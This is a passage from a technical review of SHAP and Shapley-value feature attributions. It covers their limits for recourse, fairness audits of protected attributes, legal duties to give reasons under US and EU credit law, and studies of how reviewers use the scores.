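Sensitivity and specificity are defined by the worst case, so a test can fail the theorem's standard and still give correct answers for many models. The theorem doesn't give an error rate for SHAP in general use, because that rate depends on the models and records people apply it to.

Some later papers misstate the theorem. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", but Shapley values satisfy both. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes it as a conflict between axioms, in which no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) summarises it as a proof that linear models cannot capture complex ones. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, correctly state that a complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing about a model's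 local behaviour.

The scores can be much more useful for simpler models. In a linear model, dividing a feature's score by the difference between its value and its mean gives its coefficient, which determines the effect of any change. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* points out that in an additive model, plotting a feature's scores for many records against its values reproduces the feature's curve. Looking at many records is useful because a single score gives only one point on that curve, not its slope.

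Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study how complex a model can be before a single explanation stops being informative. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other records that the prediction alone leaves possible. Interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for additive models built from such trees. The scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs for records that share at least one exact value with the record being explained. A deep enough tree can produce any set of predictions on any finite sample of other records without changing those quantities.

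If the trees have a fixed maximum depth, SHAP becomes informative. This is a weak guarantee, because SHAP counts as informative if it rules out a single pattern on a large sample. For trees of depth ten, the proof uses a sample of about a thousand records, since such a tree has at most 1,024 leaves. The result doesn't mean that the sign of a score shows which way to change a feature.

### Which way should an applicant change a feature?

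Recourse is a person's ability to change an unfavourable decision. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) searches for changes that a particular person can make to flip a classifier's prediction. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) adds a penalty for each change, so the best answer is the one that flips the prediction with the smallest penalty.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem implies that no rule based only on efficient and linear scores can guarantee better than guessing about whether an applicant seeking recourse should raise or lower a feature. The applicant needs to know more about the model, such as that it is linear, or to see its output for the proposed change. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) lists the assumptions that would turn scores into actions, such as that users change only the highest-scoring features that count against them, and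 change each in proportion to its score. The Shapley axioms do not ensure that these actions would work.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested how often changing a feature highlighted by SHAP could get a refused credit applicant approved. The study trained a boosted-tree model on credit data and examined all 23,459 applicants the model would refuse. For each changeable feature, it sampled the values each applicant could reach and checked whether changing that feature alone could lead to approval. SHAP explanations highlighted monthly income for 48.1% of these applicants, but changing income could lead to approval for only 20.6% of that group. For credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use, the figures were 32.3% and 10.7%. Some of the other applicants might have been approved after changing several features at once, but the scores didn't show which changes would be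 enough.

*GradCFA* (2026) compared SHAP with a method that ranks features by their role in generating counterfactuals, which are altered records that get a different decision. The two methods gave the same top feature for credit approval, obesity levels and fetal health. In the obesity data, holding that feature fixed reduced the counterfactuals' validity (how often they achieve the desired outcome) to 0.18. SHAP may often find a feature that matters for changing the decision, but this comparison doesn't test whether the sign of a SHAP value shows which way to change the feature.

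### Does the model respond to a watermark?

Developers also use attributions to look for spurious features, which predict the outcome in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays by relying on hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

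Suppose a feature measures the brightness of a watermark, and a developer wants to know whether small changes in brightness affect the output. The theorem implies that no test based on efficient and linear scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing at telling whether a model responds to such changes. In the one-feature construction, a third model could return 0 everywhere between $-1$ and 1 and still have the same score as A and B. So neither a zero score nor a large one shows whether the model responds to the watermark's brightness near this record.

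The answer is different if the feature records only whether a watermark is present and the model is additive. If a proportion $p$ of the background images have a watermark, the score for an image with one is $(1-p)\,[f_j(1) - f_j(0)]$. This score is zero only if the watermark has no effect or every background image has one. But interactions can still hide the effect, as they did in the regression tree, where both features were binary.

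A more direct test compares predictions with and without the suspicious feature. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. It starts with texts that contain a cue, such as a particular phrase, but whose correct label is not the one associated with that cue. If the classifier predicts the associated label significantly more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, *UNMASK* then tests the cue with counterfactual texts.

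Even a reliable test of how the model responds to a feature doesn't show whether the feature is spurious. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model use other features. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus background noise, and a second sensor measures only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. SHAP, gradients and counterfactuals can all assign importance to the second sensor because the model uses it, but its readings alone contain no information about the signal.

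### Scores, gradients and queries compared

Bilodeau and colleagues also compared methods on eight datasets, presenting the results as ROC curves. These curves show how sensitivity and specificity trade off as the threshold for answering yes changes, and guessing gives a diagonal line. They conclude that, for a precisely defined task, running the model repeatedly can outperform many complex attribution methods. They don't report the areas under the curves, so there is no single figure for the size of the advantage.

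Plain gradients, which give the output's slope at the record, are a natural alternative. The theorem doesn't apply to them because they don't generally add up to the prediction minus the average. The quadratic model shows how they compare with Shapley scores. The question is whether raising $x$ by a given amount would raise the output, and the table gives the percentage of the population for which each method answers wrongly:

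| Increase in $x$ | Sign of Shapley score | Sign of gradient | Running the model on the changed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 7% | 0% |
| 2 | 83% | 34% | 0% |

The gradient works well for small changes, but a larger change can move $x$ past the top of the curve and down the other side. The Shapley score does worse than a coin toss for larger changes. Reversing its sign would help here, but not for the model $-f$, where the correct signs are the opposite.

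*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proposes another way to avoid meeting both conditions. It keeps linearity but drops efficiency, and builds attributions from very simple functions. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but this doesn't show that its scores answer questions about recourse. Arora and colleagues instead choose the task first and learn an ordering of a model's internal components that performs well on it. This is closer to Bilodeau and colleagues' recommendation to optimise directly for the task.

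### The cost of querying the model

A lender can check one specific change, such as whether an applicant would be approved if they borrowed €1,000 less, by running the model once on the changed application. Checking every change within some range is harder, because the model might respond only to particular values or combinations of them.

Suppose a model responds only when all $d$ features lie in a certain part of their ranges at once, and that part covers 40% of each range. A randomly chosen query then finds the response with probability $0.4^d$, and $m$ independent queries find it with probability

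$$1 - (1 - 0.4^d)^m.$$

Finding it with 90% probability takes 5 queries for one feature, about 22,000 for ten and about 210 million for twenty. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows the same exponential growth in its analysis of random queries. Querying is practical for a few features that someone already suspects, but not for an unguided search through all combinations of many features.

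The calculation also assumes that the response covers a reasonably large region. If a model can change its output in an arbitrarily narrow range, no fixed number of queries can rule out a response between the points tested. Günther and colleagues find similar limits for other alternatives to SHAP. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general. Counterfactuals are also uninformative if they can be any record with a different decision. The closest such record is more useful because it guarantees that no smaller change would have altered the decision.

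Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, in general, no attribution method can both point towards a useful change whenever one exists and vary only slightly between similar records. Having both properties is possible for linear functions but impossible for some quadratic functions.

Suppose the output is $x^2$ and people want to raise it but can change $x$ only by a limited amount. Someone whose $x$ is far below zero has to lower it, and someone whose $x$ is far above zero has to raise it. If the advice is a number that varies continuously with $x$, negative for "lower" and positive for "raise", it must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point gets no direction, even though a useful change exists. Fokkema and colleagues' result also covers counterfactual explanations, and they suggest, as one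 remedy, offering several options instead of one.

A query changes the model's inputs, not the person's circumstances. Someone who takes a better-paid job may also have spent less time with their current employer, which the model may count against them. Changing one input alone may even produce an impossible record. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) notes that certain recourse methods guarantee success only if the features a person changes have no effect on other features. A query can show the model's decision on a complete new application, but someone must first work out what that application would contain.

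### Explaining a difference from a reference

A defender of SHAP can reply that it is meant to explain how a prediction differs from a reference, not to predict the effect of changing a feature. Kumar and colleagues describe the scores as explaining why the output is $f(x)$ and not the average prediction. On this reading, the score of $+2$ in the quadratic model is correct, because the output is 2 above average and $x$ is the only feature that could account for the difference.

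This is a good defence of the calculation, but the average is often the wrong reference for someone who was refused. *Rational Shapley Values* describes Ruth, an applicant whose predicted chance of success is 0.73. Approval requires 0.74 and the average is 0.70, so her scores add up to $+0.03$. They explain why she did slightly better than average, but she wants to know why she was refused. Comparing her with successful applicants would come closer to answering her question.

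*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) goes further and divides the change in output from a person's record to a chosen counterfactual. This can explain why a set of changes works once someone has found it. But as Kumar and colleagues point out, a Shapley score is not the effect of changing one feature to its reference value, even when the reference is desirable. The score is an average of marginal contributions, and that effect is only one of them.

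For example, suppose a lender's model outputs 1 if an applicant has both a deposit and a guarantor, and 0 otherwise. An applicant with neither, compared with someone who has both, gets a Shapley score of $-\tfrac12$ for each feature. Getting only one of them would leave the output at 0 rather than raise it by $\tfrac12$, while getting both would raise it to 1. The scores correctly divide the total difference, but they don't show that the applicant needs both.

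In an additive model, a feature's score equals the average drop in the output when its value is replaced with values from the background data. For other models, one could compute scores for the original record and a changed one, using the same background data, and compare them. By efficiency, the differences add up to the change in the prediction, but computing the second set of scores already involves running the model on the changed record, which gives the new prediction.

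## Auditing a model for use of a protected attribute

An auditor checking whether a lending or recidivism model relies on race needs to find out whether changing only the race entry would change the model's output, and whether the model uses a proxy, a feature such as neighbourhood that carries information about race. A near-zero Shapley score for race settles neither question, and it can result from ordinary choices such as how racial categories are grouped in the data. Tests that directly compare the model's outputs are better for answering both. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, for tracing a measured disparity to particular features.

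### Reading race and acting on a proxy

A model without race among its inputs can't use race directly, but it can still use proxies for it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features linked to the protected attribute, from complex proxies, which are sets of features jointly linked to it. A postcode can be a simple proxy for race, while a postcode and an occupation together may predict race better than either does alone.

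The interventional value function bears on whether the model reads race, and the conditional one on whether its output depends on race through other features. Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to each of two racial groups, coded $r = 1$ and $r = -1$. Neighbourhood, $z$, is also 1 or $-1$ and matches $r$ for 90% of applicants, which makes the correlation 0.8. For an applicant with $r = z = 1$, race gets these scores:

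| Model's output | Reads race? | Interventional score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | Yes | 1 | 0.6 |
| $z$ | No | 0 | 0.4 |
| $z - 0.8r$ | Yes | $-0.8$ | $-0.08$ |

The model that outputs $z$ has an interventional score of zero for race, even though its average output differs by 1.6 between the groups. The conditional score of 0.4 reflects this dependence. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional scores to detect reliance on a sensitive feature that the developer excluded. They add that an auditor could simply look for features that correlate with race. Neither approach shows that the lender did anything wrong. If $z$ were income, which a lender may have good reason to use, race would get the same score.

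A conditional score near zero doesn't show that a model ignores race either. The model that outputs $z - 0.8r$ uses race directly, but this nearly offsets the effect of neighbourhood. Adding proxies for race to the list of players can also shrink the score, as with any duplicated feature.

An interventional score of zero can also hide direct use for a particular person when positive and negative contributions cancel. Averages over a dataset avoid some of this cancellation but understate effects on small groups. Suppose a model subtracts $\beta$ points from members of a group that makes up a share $p$ of the population, and otherwise ignores race. Members score $-\beta(1-p)$ and everyone else scores $\beta p$, so the average size of the score is

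$$2\beta\,p(1-p).$$

If the group makes up 5% of the population and loses 10 points, the average size is only 0.95.

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) reports a low average of this kind for a network that predicts high incomes from US census records. Race averaged 0.010, compared with 0.891 for education, yet the network predicted high incomes for one racial group at only 56% of the rate for the other. The paper attributes this gap to proxies. That is plausible, but the low score doesn't rule out some direct use of race. The tool also compares only two groups, although the data have five racial categories.

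Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) provide clearer evidence of proxies in *Explainability for fair machine learning*. Like Frye and colleagues, they retrained a census network until its score for sex was zero, which barely changed its predictions. The gap between men's and women's average predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, because the network now used marital status and "relationship" in place of sex.

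### How age and race categories change the score

Even when the model is fixed, a protected attribute's score depends on how the data represent it. Hwang, Bell and colleagues studied this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), using boosted trees and two datasets of 2018 survey data from Virginia. ACS Income has 46,144 records and eight features for predicting whether someone earns more than \$50,000. ACS Public Coverage has 25,524 records and 16 features for predicting whether someone has public health insurance.

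They grouped age into intervals that had either equal widths or equal numbers of people. For race, they began with White, Black, Asian and Other, then merged these categories in several ways, such as White against everyone else. In one set of experiments, they retrained the model for each version of the data. On ACS Income, grouping age moved age's rank by as many as 20 places for some people. A shift that large is possible with eight features because each category of a categorical feature had its own column. When age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places.

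SHAP may not have described the models wrongly in these cases, since a model trained on coarse age groups has less information about age and may really rely on it less. The experiments with a fixed model are more worrying for an auditor. For one person in ACS Income, Hwang and colleagues replaced exact ages with the median of one of 12 equal intervals, each about six years wide. Age's score shrank in size from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank fell from first to fifth, while the predicted outcome stayed the same.

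The effect was similar for race. On ACS Public Coverage, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. For 98% of records, the explanation still added up to the model's original yes-or-no prediction, but this check is lenient because the predicted probability can change a lot without crossing the threshold.

Merging has this effect because it replaces each category's effect with an average. Suppose a model subtracts 10 points from Black applicants and otherwise ignores race. The population is 70% White, 20% Black and 10% Other. If an explanation gives everyone in a merged category that category's average effect, the scores for race are:

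| Categories in the explanation | White | Black | Other | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three separate | 2 | $-8$ | 2 | 3.2 |
| Black and Other merged | 2 | $-4.7$ | $-4.7$ | 2.8 |
| White and Black merged | $-0.2$ | $-0.2$ | 2 | 0.4 |

The model takes 10 points from every Black applicant in all three cases. Merging White and Black applicants hides this penalty because it becomes a small average loss across 90% of the population.

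Splitting an interval or category can reveal differences that a coarser version averages out. When Hwang and colleagues retrained the model with more age intervals, the average score for age rose. But giving each racial category its own column divides the credit for race among those columns. A White applicant might get one score for being White and another for not being Black, and each could rank below a feature that matters less than race as a whole. Hwang and colleagues therefore add up the scores of all the race columns. Caraker and colleagues warn that even with fixed categories, an audit's conclusion about a proxy can reverse when the developer retrains the model with a different random seed.

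### Explanations from an interested party

In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a model deciding solely by a protected attribute could still receive innocuous explanations (recounted in Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023, *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*). An innocuous explanation from the company under audit is therefore weak evidence, because a company with a discriminatory model could supply one too.

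Suppose an auditor believes that 20% of such models rely on race, and expects clean explanations for 90% of the models that do and 95% of those that don't. A clean explanation then lowers the estimate only to about 19%. A high score for race is stronger evidence, since the company has no motive to produce one.

The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that explanations can still mislead an auditor who relies on them instead of inspecting the model, even when the model's predictions are public.

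### How well the defences work

One defence is to compute scores only from realistic records. Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap, which does this, on models that decided by race alone but were hard to expose with SHAP. They used records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and crime data on US communities. In the communities data, the protected attribute was the white share of the population. Under both the interventional and the conditional value function, irrelevant features ranked first more often than race did. With ManifoldShap, race ranked first for most records, and no irrelevant feature ranked first for any record.

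This protection makes the scores somewhat less accurate about which features the model uses. In a simulation, the model used only one of two features with a correlation of 0.85. ManifoldShap ranked the unused feature first for 4% of records, compared with none for interventional scores and more than 30% for conditional ones. A stricter definition of "realistic" makes the method harder to mislead but discards more of the comparisons that show how an input affects the output.

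*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) combines SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs near the record in question. SHLIME multiplies each feature's two scores. On the defendant data, its accuracy stayed above 0.8 against weaker attacks and declined gradually against stronger ones. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't fair, because they had no attack aimed at the combined method. Multiplication also seems a poor choice for an audit, because an attack that makes either method give race a score of zero makes SHLIME's score zero too.

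*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results. Its method uses only the model's existing predictions. It learns one function per feature, so that the sum of the functions for any random subset of features predicts the output as well as possible. In each of ten experiments with misleading lending and recidivism models, the method ranked the protected attribute first in more than 89% of explanations, and in six experiments it did so in every explanation. SHAP and LIME ranked it first in at most 5% of explanations in nine of the ten experiments.

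Rule of Thumb measures how well a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes dataset so that age no longer correlated with the disease. SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance because the trained model responded to it, while Rule of Thumb gave it almost none. Rawal and colleagues count Rule of Thumb's result as a success for scientific discovery, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses age. Rule of Thumb's functions also can't represent interactions, so an attribute that helped half of the applicants and harmed the other half equally could score zero.

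Rule of Thumb suits auditors who can't run the model. Rawal and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act doesn't always let regulators test a model on new data. A common workaround is to train a stand-in model on the original's recorded inputs and outputs, then explain the stand-in. When Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings, five stand-ins had accuracies between 69% and 72%, but the SHAP results varied depending on which one was used.

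Another defence is to check the explanations themselves. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests AXE, a measure of explanation quality. In those tests, AXE always scored the correct explanation higher than the misleading ones.

Auditors can also take control of the data and settings. In the audit that Hwang and colleagues consider, the company hands over already processed data, so the auditor can't separate categories that the company merged. They recommend that audits cover these processing decisions, but don't test how much this would help. An auditor with the original records, the processing code and the deployed model could choose the categories and background data instead of the company. This wouldn't make SHAP reliable on a model built to produce misleading attributions.

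### Paired records and outcome gaps

The most direct way to test whether a model uses its race input is to change only that input and compare the outputs. This paired test needs no value function or division of credit. For the example models $r$, $z$ and $z - 0.8r$, changing $r$ from $-1$ to 1 changes the output by 2, 0 and $-1.6$, respectively. In additive models like these, interventional scores contain the same information. When features interact, the paired test can reveal more. In the hypothetical university example, a woman's gender had a score of zero, but changing the entry to "man" would have got her admitted.

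A paired test can't detect proxies, some altered records may be unrealistic, and the result depends on what the test measures. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari report that all 200 records they tested from a German credit dataset were "discriminatory". Their measure averages the predicted probabilities over different values of age and sex, then calculates the entropy of that average. But entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, so a model that gave everyone a 50% chance, whatever their age or sex, would get the maximum value. For the same records, the lowest predicted chance averaged 94% of the highest, which suggests that age and sex made little difference.

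An auditor can compare average outputs or approval rates between groups to detect proxies as well as direct use. The gaps for the three example models are 2, 1.6 and 0. The third model shows why an outcome gap can't replace a paired test. Begley and colleagues found the same pattern when they corrected a census model to give men and women similar average predictions. The corrected model made the averages similar partly by using sex to offset the effects of marital status and other features.

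A legitimate difference between applicants may explain a gap in outcomes between groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes testing whether a ranking still depends on the protected attribute after accounting for features relevant to the task. An auditor can also compare error rates, such as how often the model refuses people who would have repaid. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) notes that a model generally can't equalise approval rates, error rates and the reliability of its predictions all at once. The auditor therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters.

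Small groups also make an audit less reliable. A common US rule of thumb treats an approval rate below four-fifths of another group's as a warning sign. Suppose two groups both have a true approval rate of 50%, and the auditor knows the larger group's rate precisely. With a sample of 25 people from the smaller group, the rule gives a false warning 11% of the time. With 250 people, it gives one less than 0.1% of the time. Instead of a fixed threshold, Ferrara recommends statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group.

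Both kinds of test also need accurate data. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that when auditors have to estimate people's race from other information, their errors can hide real disparities or create false ones.

### Dividing a measured gap among features

Once an auditor has measured a gap, Shapley values can help to locate its sources. Begley and colleagues define a game in which $v(S)$ is the gap that would remain if the groups differed only in the features in $S$:

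$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \mid a=1}\,[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] - \mathbb{E}_{x \mid a=0}\,[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

Here $a$ labels the two groups, $x$ comes from one group at a time, and $X$ comes from the whole population. The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order. By efficiency, the scores add up to the measured gap. By additivity, computing ordinary interventional scores for everyone and subtracting one group's average from the other's gives the same scores.

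For the model $z - 0.8r$, neighbourhood contributes 1.6 to the gap and race contributes $-1.6$. These sum to zero, so the total alone would not have revealed either contribution. Efficiency also helps an auditor using this decomposition, because moving credit from one feature to another can't change the total. In the census network retrained not to use sex, credit moved from sex to its proxies, but the sum still equalled the gap.

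These contributions alone are not a test of fairness. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that a model's output can be independent of group membership even when features' average scores differ between groups, because the differences can cancel. The output can also depend on group membership when every feature's average is equal, because the scores can still be distributed differently. Ferrara uses more than the averages, training a classifier to guess people's group from their Shapley scores. If the classifier does better than chance, the model treats the groups differently, even if their outcomes are the same. But the classifier could also succeed because the model uses a legitimate feature that differs between groups.

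Amri-Jouidel and colleagues add significance tests for whether a feature contributes differently to each group's outcomes. They also show why the sign of each contribution matters. If income raises both men's and women's approval rates, but men's more, reducing its role narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status raises men's rate and lowers women's, reducing its role narrows the gap by lowering men's rate and raising women's.

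On census income data, the Shapley value and four related rules all detected a gap between men and women. Under most of the rules, age and working hours counted against women, while marital status counted against men. In Begley and colleagues' analysis of similar data, marital status was instead a major source of the gap against women. The two analyses handle missing features differently, which may explain the disagreement. An auditor can therefore be more confident about the size of a gap than about how much of it each feature caused.

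## Reasons given to applicants and reviewers

A lender that refuses a loan can rank the applicant's features by SHAP score and give the few that counted most against the applicant as its reasons. A human reviewer may see the same scores as a bar chart before making the final decision. US and EU law both give applicants a right to reasons, but neither requires a particular method. For a simple points-based model, SHAP scores reproduce a calculation that the US regulator accepts, but they are harder to defend as reasons when features interact. As for reviewers, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that some kinds of Shapley score made people more confident in their decisions, but none made them reliably more accurate.

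### Principal reasons in US law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender to disclose its principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily, the notice must include it. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

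Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, both for systems that give points for each factor. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. Any method with substantially similar results is also acceptable.

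A points system is an additive model, so a feature's interventional SHAP score is the applicant's points for that feature minus the average points for it in the background data. Ranking features by this score therefore matches the CFPB's comparison with all applicants if the background data include everyone who applied, and its comparison with applicants who narrowly passed if the data include only them.

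Suppose a lender requires 200 points and an applicant gets 170:

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 90 | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| Income | 40 | 60 | 20 | 62 | 22 |
| Credit utilisation | 30 | 45 | 15 | 38 | 8 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 45 | 5 | 37 | $-3$ |
| **Total** | **170** | **240** | **70** | **202** | **32** |

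Payment history is the main reason in the first comparison, and income is the main reason in the second. The CFPB accepts both answers, and both follow from correct Shapley scores. The main reason also depends on how the lender divides its data into factors. If the lender records payment history in three columns, and the applicant is 10 points short of the average for all applicants in each, income becomes the main reason in the first comparison too.

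A boosted-tree model or neural network generally doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the CFPB's two methods can't be applied directly. SHAP is one way to extend them, but the choice of value function then matters legally. Conditional scores can credit a feature that the model never used, and a notice listing that feature would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors actually scored. Interventional scores avoid this problem, but the notice can still change when the lender retrains the model with a new random seed, as Caraker and colleagues point out.

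The CFPB does not require a lender to explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A list of top SHAP features can meet this standard without telling the applicant what would have led to approval.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

EU law requires more. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The company behind the assessment told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

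The Court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible enough for them to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

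The judgment doesn't mention Shapley values, and it leaves open whether a list of scores would be enough. Such a list could help show which data mattered. But it wouldn't provide the information in the Court's example, because a score doesn't show what would happen if a feature changed.

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* reproduces. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't specify a method either, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

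The practical effect of Article 86 is uncertain at the end of 2026. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A week earlier, amendments published on EUR-Lex had postponed the main rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. They postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. The amended Act also covers most systems already in use before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For now, the GDPR therefore seems the safer basis for a refused applicant's request.

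The consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that an explanation should help people recognise possible breaches of the law, such as poor data or a lack of human oversight. SHAP scores can't do this alone, because they describe how a model's output depends on its inputs, not whether the inputs were accurate or whether anyone checked the decision.

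### Why this rather than that?

Even a notice that satisfies the law may not answer the applicant's question. Kumar and colleagues draw on Tim Miller's 2019 survey of how people explain things. Miller found that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They usually ask because they expected the other outcome, which philosophers call the foil.

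Shapley scores also have a foil, normally the average prediction, but a refused applicant often has a different one in mind. Kumar and colleagues add that there may be no possible case with the average prediction. If a model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and approves 70% of applicants, the average is 0.7, which no applicant can receive.

Kumar and colleagues also object to dividing credit among causes, using an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A species of beetle grows unusually long wings if it has either of two mutations, but only in warm conditions. Lipton thinks temperature better explains why one beetle has long wings and another does not than either mutation does. Long wings require warmth, but they can arise from either mutation. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference fundamentally at odds with splitting the result additively among the three causes.

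The conflict depends partly on the foil. For a beetle with both mutations in warm conditions, the Shapley scores against three possible baselines are:

| Compared with a beetle that has | Temperature | Mutation 1 | Mutation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mutations, in the cold | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Both mutations, in the cold | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No mutations, in the warm | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Temperature scores highest in the first comparison, so the ranking agrees with Lipton even though the credit is split. In the second, the beetles differ only in temperature, which gets all the credit. In the third, temperature correctly gets none, because both beetles were warm. One can therefore use Shapley's rule to answer a contrastive question by choosing the foil first. Averaging over a mixed background blends the answers. If the background data contain equal numbers of the last two beetles, the scores are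 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is not the answer to either question.

Choosing a good foil doesn't remove the objection entirely. Each marginal contribution contrasts having a feature with not having it, given some set of other features. Kumar and colleagues doubt that averaging all these contrasts summarizes them sensibly, since people find some far more meaningful than others. When an applicant differs from the foil in many features, most of the contrasts involve records that mix the applicant's values with the foil's, which nobody asked about.

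### What reviewers do with the scores

If the model's score is borderline, a reviewer may make the final decision. The CFPB then requires the reasons for a refusal to come from both the model's score and the reviewer's assessment. The model's SHAP scores can supply only some of those reasons, because they don't cover what the reviewer found in the application.

Early studies gave little reason to think that the scores would improve the reviewer's decision. In 2019, Weerts and colleagues evaluated SHAP for processing alerts and found no evidence that it helped people judge whether a prediction was correct, according to Kumar and colleagues. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP. Many misunderstood what the SHAP output represented but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

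Kumar and colleagues suspect that people use such scores to confirm what they already believe. They cite fieldwork by Passi and Jackson at a company where managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuitions. When some features didn't match, a data scientist reminded them that models use complex mathematics to find things people may not know. Managers who accept that reply could treat almost any list of features as support for the model.

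Oliveira e Silva and colleagues provide much more detailed evidence in their April 2026 audit. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from four public datasets (on maternal health, income and two kinds of credit) and a private dataset of card payments. Participants saw the model's risk score and the applicant's or customer's data. In most conditions they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley scores, with short generated reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

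The researchers kept the layout the same and varied the value function behind the scores. The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from seeing no explanation; for clarity, it means no difference from the average across explanations. Bold marks results whose 95% interval, calculated from the reported standard errors, excludes 1.

| Variant | Source of missing values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
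|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | **0.57** |
| Mean baseline | Each feature's mean | 1.05 | **1.49** | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Random values within a range | 0.84 | 1.02 | **0.79** |
| Interventional | Other records | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | A separate random record for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | **1.52** |
| Conditional | Records similar on the known features | 0.99 | **1.58** | 1.23 |
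| Counterfactual | Altered records with a chosen outcome | 1.02 | **1.55** | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Records with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | **1.30** | **0.68** |

No variant reliably changed accuracy. Conditional scores had the largest effect on confidence, with an odds ratio of 1.58. Someone who would otherwise report strong confidence half the time would report it about 61% of the time. All eight estimates point to higher confidence, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe as a consistent increase, but four of them, including the one for interventional scores, are too uncertain to rule out no effect.

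The accuracy results are uncertain too. For a reviewer who would be right 70% of the time without an explanation, the 95% interval for accuracy is about 65% to 80% with joint-marginal scores and about 55% to 72% with interventional scores. The study therefore found no benefit, but its results don't rule out a useful one or a serious harm.

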